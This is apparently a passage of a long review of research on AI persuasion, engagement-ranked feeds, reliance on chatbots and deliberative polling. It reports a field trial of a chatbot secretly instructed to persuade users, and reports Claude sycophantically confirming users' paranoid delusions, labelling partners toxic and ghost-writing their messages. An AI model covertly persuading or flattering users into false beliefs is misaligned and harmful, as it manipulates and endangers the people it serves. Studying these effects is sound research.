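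In *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly*, Landes, Francis and Everett (2026) asked why moral advice influences people. People may weigh the reasons and find them convincing, or they may defer, accepting a view because the adviser holds it. Participants responded to everyday dilemmas on a 100-point scale from the selfish option to the altruistic one. In one dilemma, someone has promised to sell a laptop to an uncle for $200 and then finds a stranger who will pay $300.

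In the first experiment, 189 people read advice written by AI. Those who thought a philosopher had written it found the adviser more reliable, but were no more persuaded than those who thought it came from ChatGPT. In the second, 490 people tried out an AI adviser on other problems before it advised them on the dilemma. Half of them got a useless adviser, which told one person with lazy teammates to try interpretive dance and potted plants. Its advice on the dilemma was still as persuasive as a competent adviser's.

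In the third experiment, an AI advised 663 people to choose the selfish option and gave good reasons, no reasons or absurd ones, such as that laptops become sentient and resent a low price. Advice that restated the facts but gave no reasons moved answers about 7 points towards the selfish option. With good reasons the shift works out at about 10 points, but the difference was small enough to be chance. Absurd reasons moved answers about 7 points away from the selfish option. Landes and colleagues conclude that people check whether advice seems good enough and, if it does, defer to it.

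The experiment is less damning than it looks. It is obvious why $300 is better than $200, so participants had probably thought of the main reason before the AI gave it, and even the bare recommendation repeated both prices. The last two experiments used only two dilemmas and measured answers immediately. Information may have more influence on policy questions, where people often lack the facts, which would fit the link between claims and persuasion that Hackenburg and colleagues found. A more worrying possibility is that people make a quick check on both kinds of question, and that a long list of claims passes it for the same reason that sensible-sounding advice does.

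People may also be less inclined to resist an AI. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments by Tomaino and Jung in which participants discussed matters of opinion, such as whether it is better to exercise in the morning or the evening. An AI wrote every reply, but some participants thought they were talking to a person. Those who thought they were talking to an AI argued back less and changed their minds more. In pilot studies, people rated AI as harder to persuade than a person, many of them because they thought its position was fixed in advance, so there seemed little point in arguing. Participants in the study by Landes and colleagues could only read the advice, not reply to it, which may be why the philosopher's name made no difference there. However, preferences about exercise are low-stakes, and people might resist more when they care about the subject.

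### Eight weeks of covert persuasion

In all these experiments, the researchers made sure that people received the persuasive message. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested a chatbot that had to wait for a suitable moment in a conversation before trying to persuade. They built it with web search, voice and file uploads, and recruited registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota to use it for everyday tasks. After four weeks of practice, they randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups.

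In the covert group, the chatbot had secret instructions to argue against the user's view of universal basic income (a regular government payment to everyone) whenever the subject fitted in naturally. The other two groups used an unmodified chatbot, and after eight weeks one of them also had a single, openly persuasive conversation about basic income. The researchers chose this subject because few Americans have firm views on it and it fits easily into conversations about work and money. They paid participants to hold at least ten conversations a week.

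Eight weeks of covert persuasion shifted opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, barely distinguishable from zero, while one open conversation shifted them by 0.36, about ten times as much. In a hypothetical vote on a payment of $1,500 a month, the covert campaign would have moved about 1 per cent of voters and the open conversation 21 per cent.

The covert chatbot mentioned basic income in only about 3.4 per cent of conversations, and four people in ten never saw a mention, even after the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to create more openings. But this rarity explains only part of why the covert chatbot had a smaller effect than the open conversation. The secret instructions raised the share of people who had at least one persuasive conversation by 51 percentage points. If each of those people had changed their views as much as people did in the open conversation, the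 average effect would have been 0.51 × 0.36, or about 0.18 SD, five times what the researchers found.

A passing mention presumably persuades less than an argument. In a typical covert conversation, the sentences that named basic income came to 54 words, compared with 212 in the open one. Timing probably mattered too, because the researchers measured the open conversation's effect immediately, whereas some covert mentions were weeks old by the final survey. In a side experiment before the main trial, they asked the same participants to discuss social media with a chatbot that either praised it or gave a balanced view. The praise shifted opinions by 0.17 SD, of which 0.10 SD remained three weeks later.

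Some people noticed the bias. Users of the covert chatbot were slightly more likely than the pure control group to say that their chatbot was trying to persuade them, and slightly less willing to recommend it or keep using it, though they had used it no less during the trial.

### Two readings of the gap

The field result can support the view that laboratory experiments exaggerate the danger. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, argues that being persuasive is easy, getting someone's attention is difficult, and changing a view the person already holds is harder still. On this reading, most people's lack of interest in politics protects them. Velez and colleagues cite figures from Anthropic for a week in September 2026, when about 0.5 per cent of American conversations with Claude touched on elections or voting and about 0.01 per cent included requests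 for advice on how to vote. A company that pushed harder to persuade people would be easier to catch and would risk losing customers. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, adds that any campaign or intelligence agency can now use AI that beats professional persuaders, but that there is no sign of it working on a large scale.

On the other reading, the laboratory results show what AI can do, and the field trial shows only how little opportunity it has had so far. The researchers deliberately kept the covert instructions mild and did not train the model to be more persuasive, as a determined company might. Participants also knew they were in a study and might encounter persuasive material. Opportunities will grow if more people take their political and moral questions to chatbots. Successful covert persuasion would also be hard to see, which could explain the lack of visible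 campaigns. Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, thinks AI probably doesn't yet out-persuade professionals outside the lab, but considers persuasion much harder to measure than ability in mathematics or cybersecurity.

Both readings can be true of the present. An openly persuasive conversation has a large short-term effect, but few such conversations happen, and slipping an opinion into a conversation about something else has little effect. The readings differ mainly on whether people will keep avoiding these subjects. The field trial covered one political issue for eight weeks, and its weekly surveys showed no sign of a growing effect. It can't show how consulting the same AI about marriage, work and conscience for twenty years would affect people.

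### Opinions, values and time

| Experiment | What people judged | Effect straight away | Effect later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hackenburg and colleagues, policy | Policy proposals | 12.9 points out of 100 | 1.9 points after 5 to 10 months |
| Hackenburg and colleagues, charity | How much of £1 to give away | 21 pence more | None detectable after about 4.5 months |
| Velez and colleagues, open conversation | Universal basic income | 0.36 SD | Not measured |
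| Velez and colleagues, side experiment | Social media | 0.17 SD | 0.10 SD after three weeks |
| Costello and colleagues, GPT-4o without the accuracy instruction | Whether a conspiracy theory is true | 12 to 14 points out of 100, either way | Not measured, because the researchers corrected false claims at once |
| Landes and colleagues, bare recommendation | What to do in a dilemma | About 7 points out of 100 | Not measured |
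| Teng and colleagues | How immoral an act is | 0.5 to 1.3 points on a scale of 1 to 9 | Similar after two weeks, though some control ratings also drifted |

None of these results clearly shows value change. The policy shifts persisted for months, but were much weaker. The donations cost people money, but no more than £1, and the effect disappeared. Costello and colleagues found that the shifts spread to conspiracy theories that nobody had discussed, which suggests a change in general outlook, but about facts rather than values. Changes in factual beliefs may also last longer than changes in opinion. Landes and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which conversations with ChatGPT reduced belief in conspiracy theories by about 20 per cent, with no significant rebound after two months.

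Temporary influence can do permanent harm if people make an irreversible decision before it wears off. Suppose Ana spends a month in a deliberation environment, discusses privacy with a persuasive adviser on the last afternoon, and signs a final statement of her values that evening. The statement binds her to an opinion that would have mostly faded by the following spring. A waiting period, which also guards against hasty answers, would help. In the policy experiments, about 85 per cent of the AI's effect had disappeared after five to ten months. Ana would have to avoid the adviser while she waited, because another conversation could renew the effect. Waiting would also weaken the influence of good arguments if she forgot them.

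### An adviser in a protected setting

A deliberation environment would give an AI adviser nearly everything that the covert chatbot in the field trial lacked. Ana has come to think about her values, so her adviser needn't wait for the subject to arise. She has time for long conversations and probably trusts an adviser that the organisers chose for her. If she notices a bias, she can switch to a competitor only if the organisers provide one. These conditions are much closer to the laboratory than to ordinary life, so in this respect the deliberation environment is more dangerous than the disrupted world.

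However, the experiments gave the AI a side to argue, which a well-run environment would not do. They measure how far a corrupted or badly built adviser could sway Ana, but not how far an honest one would sway her by accident. They were also short. In *Tailored to you* (2026), researchers at Google DeepMind had 992 people ask a language model for advice every day for five days. Several changes in how people dealt with the AI came mainly from repeated use, whether or not the AI had personal information about them. Keeping Ana's history from her adviser may therefore do little to stop her from growing attached to it.

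The accuracy instruction would be worth having, since it removed most of the AI's power to promote false theories and almost none of its power to correct them. It is better suited to the factual half of Ana's question, because a fact-checker can test a claim about how often hospitals lose patient records but not a claim about how much privacy a cured patient should be willing to give up. An adviser could lead her to either conclusion using only true statements. The instruction is also only as reliable as the operator who writes it, since that operator can delete it.

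A warning gives Ana some protection of her own. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand (2026) told some of their 3,208 American participants that developers can set up an AI to persuade and that it may present only one side. All participants then talked to an AI that tried to change their view on housing or another political subject. The warning roughly halved the average shift in views and did not significantly reduce general trust in AI. Also telling people which side the AI would take made no detectable difference. But the AI was always trying to persuade, so the experiments can't show whether a warning would also make people resist an honest adviser. If it would, it would slow Ana's learning as well as her corruption. The warning's effect might also wear off if she saw it every morning for a year.

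Slowing the adviser down is simpler. Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI's speed and length to find out why it was more persuasive than people. This cut its effect on opinions by about 4 points, from roughly 14, but the slow version still moved opinions about as much as a coached debater did. People in a hurry might not accept a chatbot that takes a minute and a half to send fifty words, but a setting designed for slow thought could easily adopt one. Ana would then have time to check each claim before the next one arrived.

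The moral advice experiments suggest that an adviser should keep its recommendations to itself, since a recommendation with no reasons attached was enough to move people. Lang's proposal for co-reasoning has a similar implication. But withholding the recommendation is not enough to prevent influence. Teng and colleagues instructed their chatbot never to reveal which way it was pushing, and to work through questions and comparisons in a respectful, neutral tone. It still shifted participants' ratings. Participants found it no more convincing than the chatbot that talked about cats and dogs. Teng and colleagues take this as a sign that participants hadn't noticed its influence, although the published procedure doesn't include a direct question about that. An adviser that only asks questions could be harder for Ana to resist than one that openly disagrees, because it gives her nothing to argue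 against.

If people argue less with AI because they think its mind is made up, an AI adviser might encourage Ana to argue more by showing that it can change its view, or by asking for her best objection before it continues. None of these experiments tested either approach. Human companions might also help, since people expect to be able to persuade one another.

Correction worked well for conspiracy theories, but somebody has to discover the deception first. Velez and colleagues suggest that independent auditors could repeatedly ask a chatbot the same questions and check whether its answers become more political. This should be easier with one adviser in a closed setting than with every chatbot on the market. But the organisers of such a setting could run both the adviser and the audit, so residents would need outsiders with the right to question the adviser and publish its answers.

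## Feeds and chatbots in everyday use

In the persuasion experiments, people talked with a chatbot that argued for a position. In everyday life, people mostly use feeds and chatbots for other purposes, and the eight-week trial of a covert chatbot suggested that this makes influence much weaker. To study everyday use, researchers alter the feeds of people who would be scrolling anyway, or examine records of what people ask chatbots. The feed trials have found small effects on political feelings and opinions, but they hardly measured values.

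### How a feed chooses

A platform has far more posts than Ana will read, so it scores them and shows her the highest first. The score depends on predicted engagement, or how likely she is to interact with the post. In April 2023, Twitter's program predicted ten kinds of engagement, including whether a user would reply to a post, repost it or spend at least two minutes on it (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, 2023).

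Suppose a feed ranks posts by expected points, with 1 point for a like and 20 for a reply. Ana has a 20 per cent chance of liking her sister's holiday photograph and a 1 per cent chance of replying, so it scores 0.2 + 0.2 = 0.4. Another post calls privacy campaigners the friends of criminals. She has a 2 per cent chance of liking it and a 5 per cent chance of replying, so it scores 0.02 + 1 = 1.02 and appears above the photograph. She would reply only to say how wrong the post was, but an angry reply earns as many points as any other.

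Milli and colleagues tested whether engagement-based ranking gives people what they say they want. In February 2023 they collected the first ten posts that Twitter's ranking would have shown each of 806 users, along with the ten newest posts from accounts the user followed. They mixed the two sets and asked the user about every post. The ranked posts expressed more anger (0.47 SD) and more hostility towards the other political side (0.24 SD) than the newest posts, and they left readers feeling worse about that side (0.17 SD). Users wanted the ranked posts slightly more overall (0.06 SD), but they wanted the ranked political posts less (0.18 SD).

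Asking people what they want also has a drawback. When the researchers rebuilt each feed from posts the user had said they wanted, it became less angry and less partisan, but almost entirely because it contained fewer posts from the other side and fewer attacks on the user's own side. Attacks on the other side remained about as common. The researchers had only about twenty posts per person to choose from, so a platform with a larger supply might do better. Still, if people choose feeds like these when asked, Dai's worry that they would use AI to block unwelcome messages looks reasonable.

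### Facebook and Instagram in 2020

The largest feed trials took place around the 2020 US election, when Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, worked with outside academics. For *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior*, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) replaced the ranked feeds of some consenting users with a chronological feed, which shows the newest posts first, for three months. According to the University of Texas at Austin's *First Findings Shed Light on Role of Social Media Algorithms*, posts from untrustworthy sources in users' Facebook feeds rose by 69 per cent, while uncivil posts fell by 43 per cent. People also spent about a fifth less time on the platforms. Their political knowledge, hostility towards the other party and other key attitudes did not change significantly.

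In *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023) tested whether people become more extreme because they mostly hear from those who agree with them. For three months, they showed some of their 23,377 participants fewer posts from like-minded friends, pages and groups. Such posts made up 36 per cent of the feed in the treated group, compared with 54 per cent in the control group. None of the eight political attitudes they measured changed detectably, and the trial was large enough to rule out effects of 0.12 standard deviations or more. Other members of the project ran a trial that removed all reshared posts from people's feeds. This cut the political news in those feeds by more than half, and participants knew less about the news but were no less polarised.

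In the most drastic trial, described in *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* (Iyer, 2023), researchers recruited 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users. They offered a random 27 per cent $150 to stay off the platform for the six weeks before the election, and the rest $25 to stay off for one week. Hostility between the parties fell by about 0.03 standard deviations on each platform, which was not statistically significant once the researchers corrected for the number of outcomes tested.

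This trial comes closer to a deliberation environment than any other feed research, because it removed one outside pressure completely. However, it did not give participants balanced information or anyone to deliberate with, and they could still use every other app on their phones. When Guess and colleagues made people's feeds less engaging, those people spent more time on TikTok and YouTube. The trial's result suggests that a few weeks of protection from one platform have little effect on political attitudes, but it cannot show what protection combined with organised reflection would do.

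The two academics who led the outside team, Talia Jomini Stroud and Joshua Tucker, said they did not know why attitudes had stayed the same. Three months may be too short, people had already used these platforms for years, and Facebook is only one of their sources of information. Facebook also contains less politics than its reputation suggests. Nyhan and colleagues found that political posts made up about 7 per cent of the median American user's feed in 2020.

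The chronological-feed trial also had a problem with its control group. Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024), in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, point out that Meta made 63 emergency changes to its ordinary feed around the election to limit false claims about voter fraud. The trial therefore compared the chronological feed with a ranked feed that was filtered more strictly than usual. In a separate set of Meta's data, the share of news views that went to untrustworthy sources fell by about 24 per cent during this period. That could explain much of ranking's apparent advantage over chronological order in keeping out untrustworthy posts. It doesn't show that attitudes would have changed with a normal control group, but it does mean that a company can alter an experiment while it is running.

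### Ranking on X

Later researchers found ways to work without a platform's permission. For *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization* (2024; published in *Science* in 2025), Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues wrote a browser extension that rearranged people's feeds on X (formerly Twitter) as they loaded. A language model flagged political posts that expressed at least four of eight hostile attitudes, such as contempt for the other party, support for political violence and opposition to cooperation between the parties. These posts made up about 11 per cent of what participants saw. For one week in the summer of 2024, the extension moved them far down some participants' feeds and added more of them to other participants' feeds.

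In an experiment with 1,256 participants on X, people who saw fewer hostile posts felt 2.1 points warmer towards the other party than their control group on a scale from 0 to 100, while those who saw more felt 2.5 points colder than theirs. Each shift is about as large as the change in Americans' feelings over three years, though the margins of error nearly included zero. People who saw fewer hostile posts also felt less angry and sad while scrolling, but this difference had disappeared by the survey after the experiment. Three-quarters of participants noticed no effect on their experience of X.

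The Facebook trials may have missed such an effect because they changed feeds imprecisely. Switching to chronological order removes some hostile posts but adds others. The participants on X also saw much more politics to begin with, about 32 per cent of the posts in their feeds, partly because Piccardi and colleagues excluded people who saw almost none.

*The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger experiment on X that suggests another explanation. In the summer of 2023, the researchers paid 4,965 American users to stay on either the ranked feed or the chronological one, assigned at random, for about seven weeks. Some participants therefore switched ranking on, others switched it off, and the rest kept the feed they had.

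Switching people from the chronological feed to the ranked one moved their opinions in a conservative direction, by 0.12 standard deviations on an index of policy and current events. Of those switched, 25 per cent called the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, compared with 20 per cent of those who kept the chronological feed. The share without a positive view of Ukraine's president was 41 per cent among those switched and 33 per cent among the others. Switching people from the ranked feed to the chronological one had no comparable effect, even though that comparison included about three times as many people.

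Gauthier and colleagues attribute the difference to lasting changes in whom users followed. The ranked feed promoted posts by conservative activists, and some users began following those activists and kept following them after returning to chronological order. A trial that only switches ranking off, as the one on Facebook and Instagram did, can therefore find no effect even if ranking changed people's views when they first encountered it.

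This is an example of poor correctability. Ana can turn off the ranked feed in a second, but she still follows the accounts she found through it and may see no reason to remove them. If she then entered a deliberation environment, she would bring the resulting opinions with her. The evidence is limited, though, because only about a quarter of participants had been using the chronological feed before the trial, and people who avoid the default setting may respond unusually to ranking. The conservative direction of the effect may also be specific to X.

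Neither switch changed which party people identified with or how they felt about the other party. The University of St.Gallen's *Algorithm on X effects political views in the USA* suggests that such identities may need much longer than a few weeks to shift. They may also be harder for a feed to change, and a seven-week trial cannot show which explanation is right.

### Trials of friendlier rankings

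If ranking can make people a little more hostile, a different ranking might make them less so. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker et al., 2026) tested five alternatives on Facebook, Reddit and X at once, with 9,386 people, for up to six months around the 2024 election. One ranking promoted posts that showed qualities such as compassion, curiosity and reasoning. Another did the same and also demoted insults and outrage. A third showed people posts that contradicted stereotypes of the two parties, a fourth showed posts that both sides would probably value, and a fifth showed articles from 95 news outlets with differing politics.

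Across all five, the gap between people's warmth towards their own party and towards the other shrank by 1.5 points out of 100. The researchers' broader index of hostility fell by 0.027 standard deviations, and trust in other people rose by 1.7 points. The researchers found no effect on support for political violence, empathy with the other side, knowledge of the news or well-being. The effects may be small partly because the extension worked only on desktop computers, while most people scroll on their phones.

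The friendlier feeds did not badly damage the platforms' business. Daily use fell by 0.37 minutes on Facebook and 0.2 on Reddit, and rose by 0.32 on X. The feeds apparently made people a little less hostile, but participants also reported slightly worse experiences (by 0.038 standard deviations), mainly with the rankings that added news or contradicted stereotypes.

Kellogg Insight's *Can We Take the Doom Out of Scrolling?* describes a trial on Bluesky, a smaller social network that lets outsiders build their own feeds. The trial gave 2,000 users an engagement-based feed, a chronological feed, or one that showed less from the politically extreme accounts that engagement ranking tends to amplify. Over eight weeks around the 2024 election, the engagement-based feed increased moral outrage and political content and made users worse at perceiving social norms, Northwestern University (2026) reports.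 Misperceiving norms is a plausible first step towards value change. A user who wrongly concludes that nobody else minds losing their privacy may stop defending their own, and later stop caring about it. The reported findings cover only the first of these steps, the mistaken impression of other people.

A deliberation environment with more than a few residents would also need a ranking rule to determine whose contributions people read first. *Social media algorithms shape the beliefs people form* (Max Planck Institute for Human Development, 2026) describes an experiment in which ranking posts by their approval across different groups helped produce consensus, while a rule called intelligence-based ranking made judgements more accurate. Designers would have to choose between such rules, and for questions of value they could not check accuracy against a known answer.

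| Trial | Length | What changed | Main result | What it concerns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guess and colleagues | 3 months | Chronological order on Facebook and Instagram | No significant change in key attitudes | Political attitudes and knowledge |
| Nyhan and colleagues | 3 months | A third fewer posts from like-minded sources | Effects of 0.12 SD or more ruled out | Political attitudes and beliefs |
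| Leaving the platform, as Iyer describes | 6 weeks | No Facebook or no Instagram | Hostility down 0.03 SD, not significant | Feelings about parties |
| Piccardi and colleagues | 1 week | Fewer or more hostile posts on X | About 2 points warmer or colder out of 100 | Feelings about the other party |
| Gauthier and colleagues | 7 weeks | Ranking on X switched on or off | 0.12 SD when switched on, nothing comparable when switched off | Opinions on current issues |
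| Stray and colleagues | Up to 6 months | Five friendlier rankings | Hostility down 0.027 SD | Feelings about parties |
| Northwestern University | 8 weeks | Three feeds on Bluesky | More outrage and poorer perception of norms with engagement ranking | Attention and beliefs about others |

None of these results measures what people care about for its own sake. The closest is part of Gauthier and colleagues' index, in which people ranked policy areas by importance. Those who switched to the ranked feed gave more priority to subjects such as crime, immigration and inflation. But someone may move crime up the list because they care more about safety, or only because they now believe that crime is rising.

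### Slow effects and shared ones

An effect too small to detect in three months could still be large after ten years. Suppose a feed shifts people's views by 0.03 SD every three months, well below what Nyhan and colleagues could rule out. If none of the shift fades, it adds up to 1.2 SD after ten years, a very large change. If half of the accumulated shift fades every three months, the total never rises above 0.06 SD. The persuasion experiments, in which most of the AI's effect on policy views had gone within a year, point towards the smaller figure. But those participants had a single conversation, whereas feed users are exposed every day, and users on X kept following the accounts they had started to follow.

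Ranking can also reach Ana indirectly. If researchers give her a chronological feed, her friends still share what they find in their ranked feeds. She may also follow accounts that ranking once suggested to her. Milli and colleagues note that this makes the chronological feed partly a product of the ranked one.

Ranking may have its greatest influence on the people who write the posts. A politician who learns that insults reach more people than arguments may start to insult people, on the platform and elsewhere. If this made every voter ten points more hostile, the trial would show no difference between the treatment and control groups, because both are exposed to the same politicians. Stray and colleagues expect that changing the ranking across a whole platform would reduce hostility more than their experiment did, because journalists and politicians would have a reason to post more constructively.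 This is reasonable, but creators might also learn to imitate compassion without feeling any.

The case for a deliberation environment has the same gap. A setting that shelters a few hundred people does not change the incentives of anyone outside it. If feeds do harm mainly through their effects on public life, the residents will face that harm again when they go home.

### Handing judgement to a chatbot

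People ask chatbots what to think and do, whereas feeds select what they read. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude from one week in December 2025. They looked for conversations that could leave users with false beliefs, and for those in which users handed over to Claude their moral judgements or the decisions and actions that ought to express their own values.

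In one group of conversations, people repeatedly asked whether a partner was manipulative or whether they were in the wrong themselves. Claude called partners "toxic" or "narcissistic" and told users to leave, without helping them work out what they would accept in a relationship. In other conversations, it wrote users' romantic messages in full and told them how many hours to wait before sending them, and users came back to ask what to say next.

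A severe risk of false beliefs was rare, appearing in 0.076 per cent of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Severe cases of handing over moral judgements and of handing over actions were both rarer, though each occurred in more than one conversation in 10,000. Moderate cases were more common. The researchers grouped 7,883 conversations, roughly one in 190 of the whole sample, in which users handed over moral judgements to a moderate or severe degree.

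The average combines subjects with very different levels of risk. About 8 per cent of conversations on relationships and lifestyle carried a moderate or severe risk of at least one kind, compared with under 1 per cent of those on software development, which made up some 40 per cent of all use. Residents of a deliberation environment would talk to their adviser about how to live, so the higher figure is more relevant to them.

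All these rates count conversations rather than people. One in 1,300 could mean that many users have had one such conversation, or that a small number have them every day. The ratings are also approximate, because another version of Claude classified the conversations. More than 95 per cent of its ratings fell within one step of a human's, but on a four-step scale, one step can be the difference between moderate and severe. Anthropic has since released newer models, so the rates may have changed.

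A conversation can also be risky without causing harm. A person who asks Claude whether a friend behaved badly may get a sensible answer and agree with it for good reasons. Because transcripts seldom reveal what users value, Sharma and colleagues also searched for signs that harm had occurred. They found people adopting or acting on false beliefs in 0.048 per cent of conversations, and taking actions at odds with their values in 0.018 per cent. They found no case in which someone had clearly made a moral judgement that was not their own.

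That zero is weak evidence of safety. The method could detect such a case only if the user recognised the problem and said so in the same conversation, and someone whose values the chatbot had changed would probably not see a problem.

### Flattery and delusion

Sharma and colleagues found that Claude misled people more often by agreeing too readily with what they already believed than by inventing things, which it seldom did. Researchers call such agreement sycophancy. One well-known cause is that companies train chatbots partly on people's ratings of their answers, and people often like to hear that they are right.

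The ratings in the study fit that explanation. Among conversations users chose to rate, those with a moderate or severe risk received more approval than average. The researchers also tested a preference model, a program that scores possible answers during training. Its makers had trained it to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers, but it sometimes gave the riskier answer a higher score. A company that trains on immediate approval therefore has much the same incentive as the recommender in the formal models. Risky conversations made up a growing share of rated conversations between late 2024 and late 2025. The researchers do not know why, and the people who send ratings may have changed over that year.

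At its worst, a chatbot's agreement can lead to a delusional spiral, in which a person proposes something false, the chatbot confirms it, and the person builds on the confirmation. In one group of conversations, users suspected that relatives, colleagues or intelligence services were watching them. Over thirty to fifty or more exchanges, Claude treated technical glitches and coincidences as proof, with replies such as "CONFIRMED" and "SMOKING GUN". Some users asked whether they were crazy and took each reassurance as further evidence. With similar encouragement, others came to believe they were prophets or gods. A smaller group acted on such beliefs by ending relationships, sending confrontational messages or preparing public announcements, and some lost money or faced legal trouble.

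Sharma and colleagues also cite work by Østergaard and others that links long conversations with chatbots to delusions and real harm. Case reports can show that a chatbot agreed with a delusion at every step and what the person did afterwards, but not whether the person would have stayed well without the chatbot. Suppose one adult in 10,000 becomes delusional each year for reasons unrelated to software. ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users in 2025, so about 80,000 of them would become delusional in a year anyway, and many would presumably mention their delusions to the chatbot. Case reports also leave out people whom a chatbot calmed down or persuaded to see a doctor.

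To estimate the effect, researchers would need to compare the rate of new delusions among chatbot users with the rate among similar people who don't use chatbots. The study of Claude doesn't include this comparison. Experiments by Costello and colleagues show that a chatbot can increase belief in a conspiracy theory when it argues for one, so it is plausible that chatbots contribute to delusions. But it is unknown how often an odd idea becomes an illness because of chatbot use when it would not otherwise have become one.

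### Approval and regret

Whether feeds and chatbots pass the endorsement test depends partly on when users judge them. Users click on angry political posts but say afterwards that they would rather not see them. In *Social Media Feed Elicitation* (2026), an interviewer helped people describe what they wanted from a feed before the system built one. They approved of 56 per cent of its posts, compared with 50 per cent in a baseline feed, and the interview also seemed to raise their standards.

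Time away from a platform also has small effects. After six weeks off Facebook, people trusted the political information on it 0.04 SD less. The researchers thought the break had made people more aware of how much poor information they had been seeing. Their emotional state was also 0.06 SD better. The French trial in *Facebook increases political knowledge, reduces well-being* found a similar result, and the average gain in well-being across such trials is about 0.05 SD. But people who left Facebook knew less about the news. These findings concern mood, trust and knowledge, and someone could feel better without a platform while still endorsing every value they acquired there.

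Chatbot users who had sent messages that Claude wrote for them often regretted it at once. Some said "It wasn't me," or wished they had trusted their own intuition. Most users who had taken up false beliefs expressed no regret and went on believing them. The people who sent the messages still had their old standards and could see that the words didn't fit them, while those with new beliefs judged what had happened by those beliefs. Regret is therefore a fairly good sign that something went wrong, but a lack of regret is less informative the more deeply a person has changed.

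Continued use doesn't prove approval either. Ana may stay on a platform because her friends are there, and still wish that nobody used it. The deactivation trials paid individuals to leave while most of their friends stayed, so a participant like Ana could not learn from them what life would be like if everyone left together. To find out whether she endorses the platform, researchers would have to ask her about both leaving alone and everyone leaving together. A deliberation environment that admitted whole groups of friends could let them try leaving together for a while before they answered.

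## Experiments with organised deliberation

The feed trials only removed one pressure from people's lives. In experiments with organised deliberation, participants also get balanced information, a moderator and people who disagree with them, usually for between an hour and a few days. A weekend of deliberation can change opinions much more than months on an altered feed, though the direction of the change depends on who takes part and what rules they follow.

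### How a deliberative poll works

An ordinary opinion poll records what people think about subjects that many of them have hardly considered. A deliberative poll is meant to show what they would think if they had time, good information and a chance to hear the other side. The political scientist James Fishkin began developing the method in the late 1980s and ran the first one in Britain in 1994 (Colorado Politics, 2026).

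*Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?* (Fishkin, Siu and colleagues, 2021) describes the procedure. Organisers first survey a random sample of the public, before anyone has seen any material. They then bring the participants together, usually for a long weekend, and divide them at random into small groups. Everyone gets a booklet with the arguments for and against each proposal. An advisory committee of people with opposing views has checked the booklet for balance and accuracy. A moderator takes each group through the arguments on both sides without hinting at a personal view. The groups also agree on questions for panels of experts who disagree with one another. Everyone then answers the original survey again, confidentially. Where possible, a control group answers both surveys without reading the booklet or joining the discussions.

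Unlike a citizens' assembly, which has to produce recommendations, a deliberative poll doesn't require participants to agree on anything. The organisers also don't allow a show of hands, so participants can disagree with their group without saying so.

In earlier polls that separated the effects of information and discussion, people who received only the information changed their opinions little or not at all. Posting everyone the booklet would be much cheaper, but it would probably have little effect. The size of the groups may matter too. Ana has little reason to study trade policy when she has one vote among millions in a national election, but in a group of thirteen the others will want to know what she thinks and why.

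### America in One Room

In September 2019, 526 registered American voters spent a long weekend in Dallas discussing immigration, the economy, health care, the environment and foreign policy. A control group of 844 voters from the same national survey panel did not attend. Both groups rated 47 proposals from 0 (strongly oppose) to 10 (strongly favour).

Fishkin and colleagues classed 26 of the proposals as extremely polarised. On each, at least 15 per cent of Republicans had chosen one end of the scale, at least 15 per cent of Democrats had chosen the other, and most members of each party who had an opinion leaned towards their party's end. By the end of the weekend, the parties' averages had moved closer together on 22 of the 26. The control group's views hardly changed.

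| Proposal | Republicans, before and after | Democrats, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Admit fewer refugees | 7.1 → 4.7 | 3.3 → 2.4 |
| Keep protecting immigrants who arrived illegally as children | 4.6 → 6.1 | 8.7 → 9.3 |
| Rejoin a Pacific trade agreement | 4.2 → 6.2 | 7.2 → 8.6 |
| Give every newborn a government savings bond | 2.7 → 1.4 | 6.8 → 3.5 |
| Raise the minimum wage to $15 an hour | 3.3 → 2.6 | 8.3 → 6.3 |
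| Adopt a Green New Deal | 3.5 → 3.0 | 8.1 → 7.9 |

These are large shifts. The share of Republicans who wanted to admit fewer refugees fell from 65 to 34 per cent, and the share of Democrats who supported the savings bond fell from 62 to 21 per cent. Democrats worried about the cost of some of their party's proposals, and about a national minimum wage that took no account of local differences. In the table, "closer together" means that the gap between the parties narrowed, even if one party moved away from the middle. On refugees, Democrats moved away from the middle, but Republicans moved more in the same direction. On the Green New Deal, the gap widened slightly.

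The two parties also came to dislike each other less. On a scale from 0 to 100, Democrats' warmth towards Republicans rose from 19 to 33, and Republicans' warmth towards Democrats rose from 20 to 35. A week of seeing fewer hostile posts on X changed warmth by about 2 points. The comparison favours the weekend, because participants gave their final ratings just before leaving a hotel where they had spent three days with the same dozen or so people. Some may have been rating their new acquaintances more than the other party.

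Movement towards agreement doesn't show that anyone's judgement improved. Participants became markedly more sympathetic to immigrants, although the organisers had tried to balance the booklet and the panels. Perhaps Republicans had rarely heard the other side's arguments, or some participants' stories about relatives and friends without legal papers were especially moving. The shift could also have come from a slant that the committee missed in the material. More than 90 per cent of participants strongly disagreed that their moderator had tried to influence the group, but people can't report a bias they haven't noticed, and the question didn't cover the booklet.

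### When discussion makes people more extreme

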